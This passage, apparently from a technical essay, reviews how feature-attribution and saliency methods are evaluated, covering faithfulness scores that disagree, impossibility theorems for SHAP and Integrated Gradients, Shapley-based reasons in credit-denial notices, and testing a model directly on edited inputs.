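| x₁ alone and x₂ alone | (1, 1) |
| The same, plus both together, all weighted equally | (⅔, ⅔) |
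| The same, with so much weight on removing both that the attributions must add up to 1 | (½, ½) |

Occlusion produces the top map, and the Shapley value produces the bottom one. No well-known method produces the middle map, but a researcher who chose equal weights could publish a new method that does and report a perfect ranking.

Rawal and colleagues extend the criticism to PGI, the score that adds noise to a map's top features, and call it otherwise interchangeable with LIME. PGI is less similar to LIME than they claim, because it doesn't compare predicted changes with real ones. A map scores higher on PGI when it picks the features whose perturbation changes the output most, but this also determines in advance which features the top-scoring map must pick.

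Every score has some best possible map, so having a built-in winner isn't a fault in itself. For AXE, for example, a program could search for the features whose nearest neighbours best reproduce each prediction. Circularity is harmful when researchers choose the perturbations for convenience and then present the winner as the most faithful method in general. If the perturbations are exactly the changes a user cares about, a method that fits them is what the user needs.

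### Eight methods as one approximation problem

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight common explanation methods all approximate the network near the input with a linear model. They differ in how they vary the input and in whether they match the network's outputs or its gradients.

| How the input varies | What the linear model has to match | Method |
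|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added | Outputs | C-LIME |
| Gaussian noise added | Gradients | SmoothGrad, or the gradient as the noise vanishes |
| Whole input scaled by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients | Integrated Gradients, or gradient times input if the number stays close to 1 |
| Random sets of features switched off | Outputs | LIME and KernelSHAP, with different weights |
| One feature at a time switched off | Outputs | Occlusion |

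Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme, so the argument doesn't cover them.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this scheme. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least D. For example, the term 4·min(a, 1) rises from 0 to 4 and then stays flat. Between a = 0 and a = 2, every straight line is off by at least 1 point somewhere. The flat line at 4 fits exactly when a is above 1 but is off by 4 points at a = 0.

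The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof constructs a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fits the model badly, and nobody may ever ask about that neighbourhood. The theorem also doesn't affect how explanations rank within a given neighbourhood. Han and colleagues accept this and conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile only when the neighbourhood hasn't been specified.

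Their experiments show that the problem also arises with ordinary tests. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then perturbed the features each method ranked lowest. A better explanation should produce a smaller change in the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same split with other models, with data on home loans, and when they perturbed the top features.

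Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by whether their explanation of a linear model recovers the model's weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous data. Integrated Gradients and the methods that switch features off return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so Han and colleagues recommend them for continuous data only after a modification, if at all. This rule excludes methods partly because of their units, since dividing each output by the feature's value recovers the weight unless that value is zero.

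The better argument against switching features off uses a sine wave. If the model computes sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off (x = 0). A method that tests only those two values can't detect that the output rises to 1 halfway between them.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask how reliably a user can distinguish between two possible model behaviours using only an explanation. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score.

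Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values beyond the range the user asks about, and the reference inputs include some of those values. Second, the class of possible models contains every function that shows the behaviour in question within that range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

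Call the two behaviours "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the chance that the user recognises a rising model, and sensitivity the chance that she recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, for any rule that uses only the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The applicant therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

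The proof builds two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour. With one feature t, an input of 2 and a reference of 0, these will do:

f₁(t) = max(0, t − 1) and f₂(t) = min(t, 3 − t)

f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But raising t to 2.1 increases f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.9. By linearity, the construction extends to any number of features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

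A feature can have an attribution of zero and still change the output when its value changes. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result.

Despite the theorem, most methods give the right answer for a linear model. The gradient also gives the right answer for small enough changes, though how small depends on how sharply the model can bend. A user who can run the model can also try a higher income.

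### How much the theorem settles

Requiring a guarantee for the worst possible model may be too strict, since trained networks could be better behaved than the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

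On images, every method performed close to chance. Each feature was a single pixel, so this result is only limited evidence against saliency maps. A map can correctly show that a classifier relies on a dog's face even if slightly changing one pixel of the face has no predictable effect.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model. But f₁ and f₂ have only two linear pieces each. The paper's own theorem also concerns simple functions, and shows that ordinary attributions fail with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes attributing importance to whole groups instead.

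A stronger objection is that the theorem is about a question that SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't address. Both methods take the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference, and divide it among the input features. The theorem shows that users can't safely infer from this how a further change to the input would affect the output. It doesn't compare methods on every question, so it can't prove that no single best ranking exists, but it gives a reason to expect the ranking to change with the question.

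Other papers often overstate it. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

Caraker and colleagues' theorem is about ranking features, not explanation methods. If two features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally accurate models that rank them in opposite orders. A single ranking for all those models must either declare a tie or be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This helps someone studying a dataset, but averaging over other models hides which of the two features a deployed model uses, which someone explaining that model needs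 to know.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than the models consistent with the prediction alone. Complexity here means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Under this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, because a function with a known slope at one point can take almost any value a short distance away. SHAP is also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

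Gradients become informative if we also assume limits on the model's slope and curvature, and SHAP does if we also assume shallow trees. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. These results are for tabular data and don't show that either method is better. They suggest that a user choosing between two maps may gain more from a guarantee about the model than from a better ranking of the methods.

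### Eight scores and one unfinished definition

Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to the word "faithful". They write eight scores in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results.

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Predicted change close to the real one | Mean |
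| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets replaced | Total attribution tracks the drop | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large drop | Single comparison |
| AOPC | Top features replaced step by step | Large drop | Mean |
| PGI | Top features perturbed | Large change | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only top features kept | Small drop | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High output | Mean |
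| PGU | Remaining features perturbed | Small change | Mean |

ROAR falls outside this scheme because it trains new models.

They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows scores for three maps, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from each map's top two features.

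| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map ranks first once. The map that ranks first on infidelity matches every single-feature drop exactly, but its top two features do little on their own, and removing both does less damage than removing either other pair.

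One contrived model is enough to establish rank non-equivalence, so two scores could meet the definition and still agree on nearly every real photograph. Evidence that scores conflict in practice has to come from comparisons such as LATEC.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to ambiguity in what a map's highlighting means. The highlighted features can be read as the ones the prediction depends on, or as the ones sufficient to produce it. Accuracy has a definite meaning only after someone chooses a reading. On this view, the eight scores define accuracy in different ways, and it is a mistake to ask which is correct before deciding what the explanation is for.

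### The case for plain measurement error

A competing interpretation is that many scores are meant to measure the same thing and some measure it badly. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their common form reproduces each score exactly, so the scores differ in what they define, not in how well they compute it. This reply is weak because the form would reproduce a badly designed score just as exactly, much as an exact formula can describe a bathroom scale that adds two kilos.

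Several earlier results favour the rival reading, that rankings disagree because of measurement error. No sensible meaning of "faithful" justifies an edge filter or a random ordering winning a deletion test. When Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels more naturally, rankings with and without retraining went from almost unrelated to closely matched, so much of their disagreement was evidently error.

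Measurement error can't explain all of the disagreement. In the "A or B" model, we know the formula and can compute every drop exactly, yet deletion and insertion still measure different things. Both readings are partly right. Researchers can fix disagreement caused by strange fills or too few samples, but disagreement between "necessary" and "sufficient" would remain even with perfect measurement. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement over the choice of reference value could be of either kind.

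### Credit denials as a test case

A case study of credit refusals shows how much specifying a use narrows the choice of explanation. American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and selects the factors with the largest contributions.

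The law's purpose favours a reference near the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. One of the regulator's examples likewise compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow a reference near the threshold but illustrate their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

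The problem is harder when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to the log-odds of default when they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the high credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either factor in the notice.

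Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve the problem.

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Factors named | Reduction if the applicant fixes both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, enquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when fixed alone | Short history, high credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when fixed as a pair | Late payments and either short history or high credit use | 7 |

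The last rule gives the most useful advice here, but it omits one of two factors with identical roles. An applicant whose record contains an error in the omitted factor wouldn't know to check it. Notices are also supposed to deter discrimination, so they need to disclose the factors the lender relied on, even those the applicant can't change. Part of the score therefore depends on judgement even when the law defines the explanation's use.

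### Choosing a score from the use, or reporting several

The most direct response is to choose the score based on the intended use. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow would score saliency maps by removing snow from the images, while an applicant's adviser would score explanations using changes the applicant could make. But readers could then infer little from a method's rank in one paper about its rank for another purpose. A researcher could also manipulate the ranking by picking the use that favours a new method.

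Sarpong and Commey, like Tomsett and colleagues, advise using several scores, and they want researchers to report where the scores disagree. They also offer a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind an attribution. Reporting several scores makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but it doesn't pick a clear winner. Averaging the scores can produce one, but the result depends on which scores are included and how many there are of each kind. In the four-feature example, the map (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best average rank over all three scores. Without sufficiency, all three maps tie. If a fourth score is added that ranks the maps as comprehensiveness does, (2, 1, 4, 3) ties with (2, 4, 3, 1).

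### Combining maps and trusting agreement

Another response is to combine the maps instead of choosing one method. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's attributions to ranks and averages them, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. It measures agreement by the overlap of top features, or by whether two methods place the same cases close together.

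Averaging works when the maps are noisy estimates of one quantity, such as repeated runs of KernelSHAP with few samples, but it can go wrong when they measure different things. In the three-feature model, the average ranks from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are 2.33 for a, 1.67 for b and 2 for c, so the combined map puts b first. But c has the largest effect for a small change, and a has the largest effect when set to zero, so b is not the most important feature by either measure.

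Weighting by agreement makes this worse. The gradient and gradient times input have the same top two features, so they gain weight, while Integrated Gradients, the only one of the three that detects the effect of removing a, loses weight.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct when something other than the model's behaviour could have produced it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every method that satisfies completeness and linearity must return the same map for a given reference, so agreement among these methods adds no evidence. Han and colleagues likewise found that methods clustered according to how they vary the input.

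Agreement between two methods is more informative when they measure different things. If the gradient and occlusion both rank the same feature first, that feature matters most both for small changes and for removal, and the user doesn't have to choose between the methods, although they could still share a fault.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a classifier relies on snow, a developer can edit the snow out of some wolf photographs and check whether the predictions change. This doesn't require ranking explanation methods. The developer must still decide what replaces the snow, but that decision is now an explicit part of the question.

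They prove that this approach can work where complete and linear methods have no guarantee. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. Under that limit, a noticeable change anywhere in a range must extend over a stretch of it, so enough random samples will almost certainly land there. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

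Direct testing takes exponentially more computation as more features are tested together, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way. It also requires access to the model and a hypothesis to test. A saliency map can supply the hypothesis, and the map doesn't have to come from the best method, because running the model on edited photographs will show whether the hypothesis was right.
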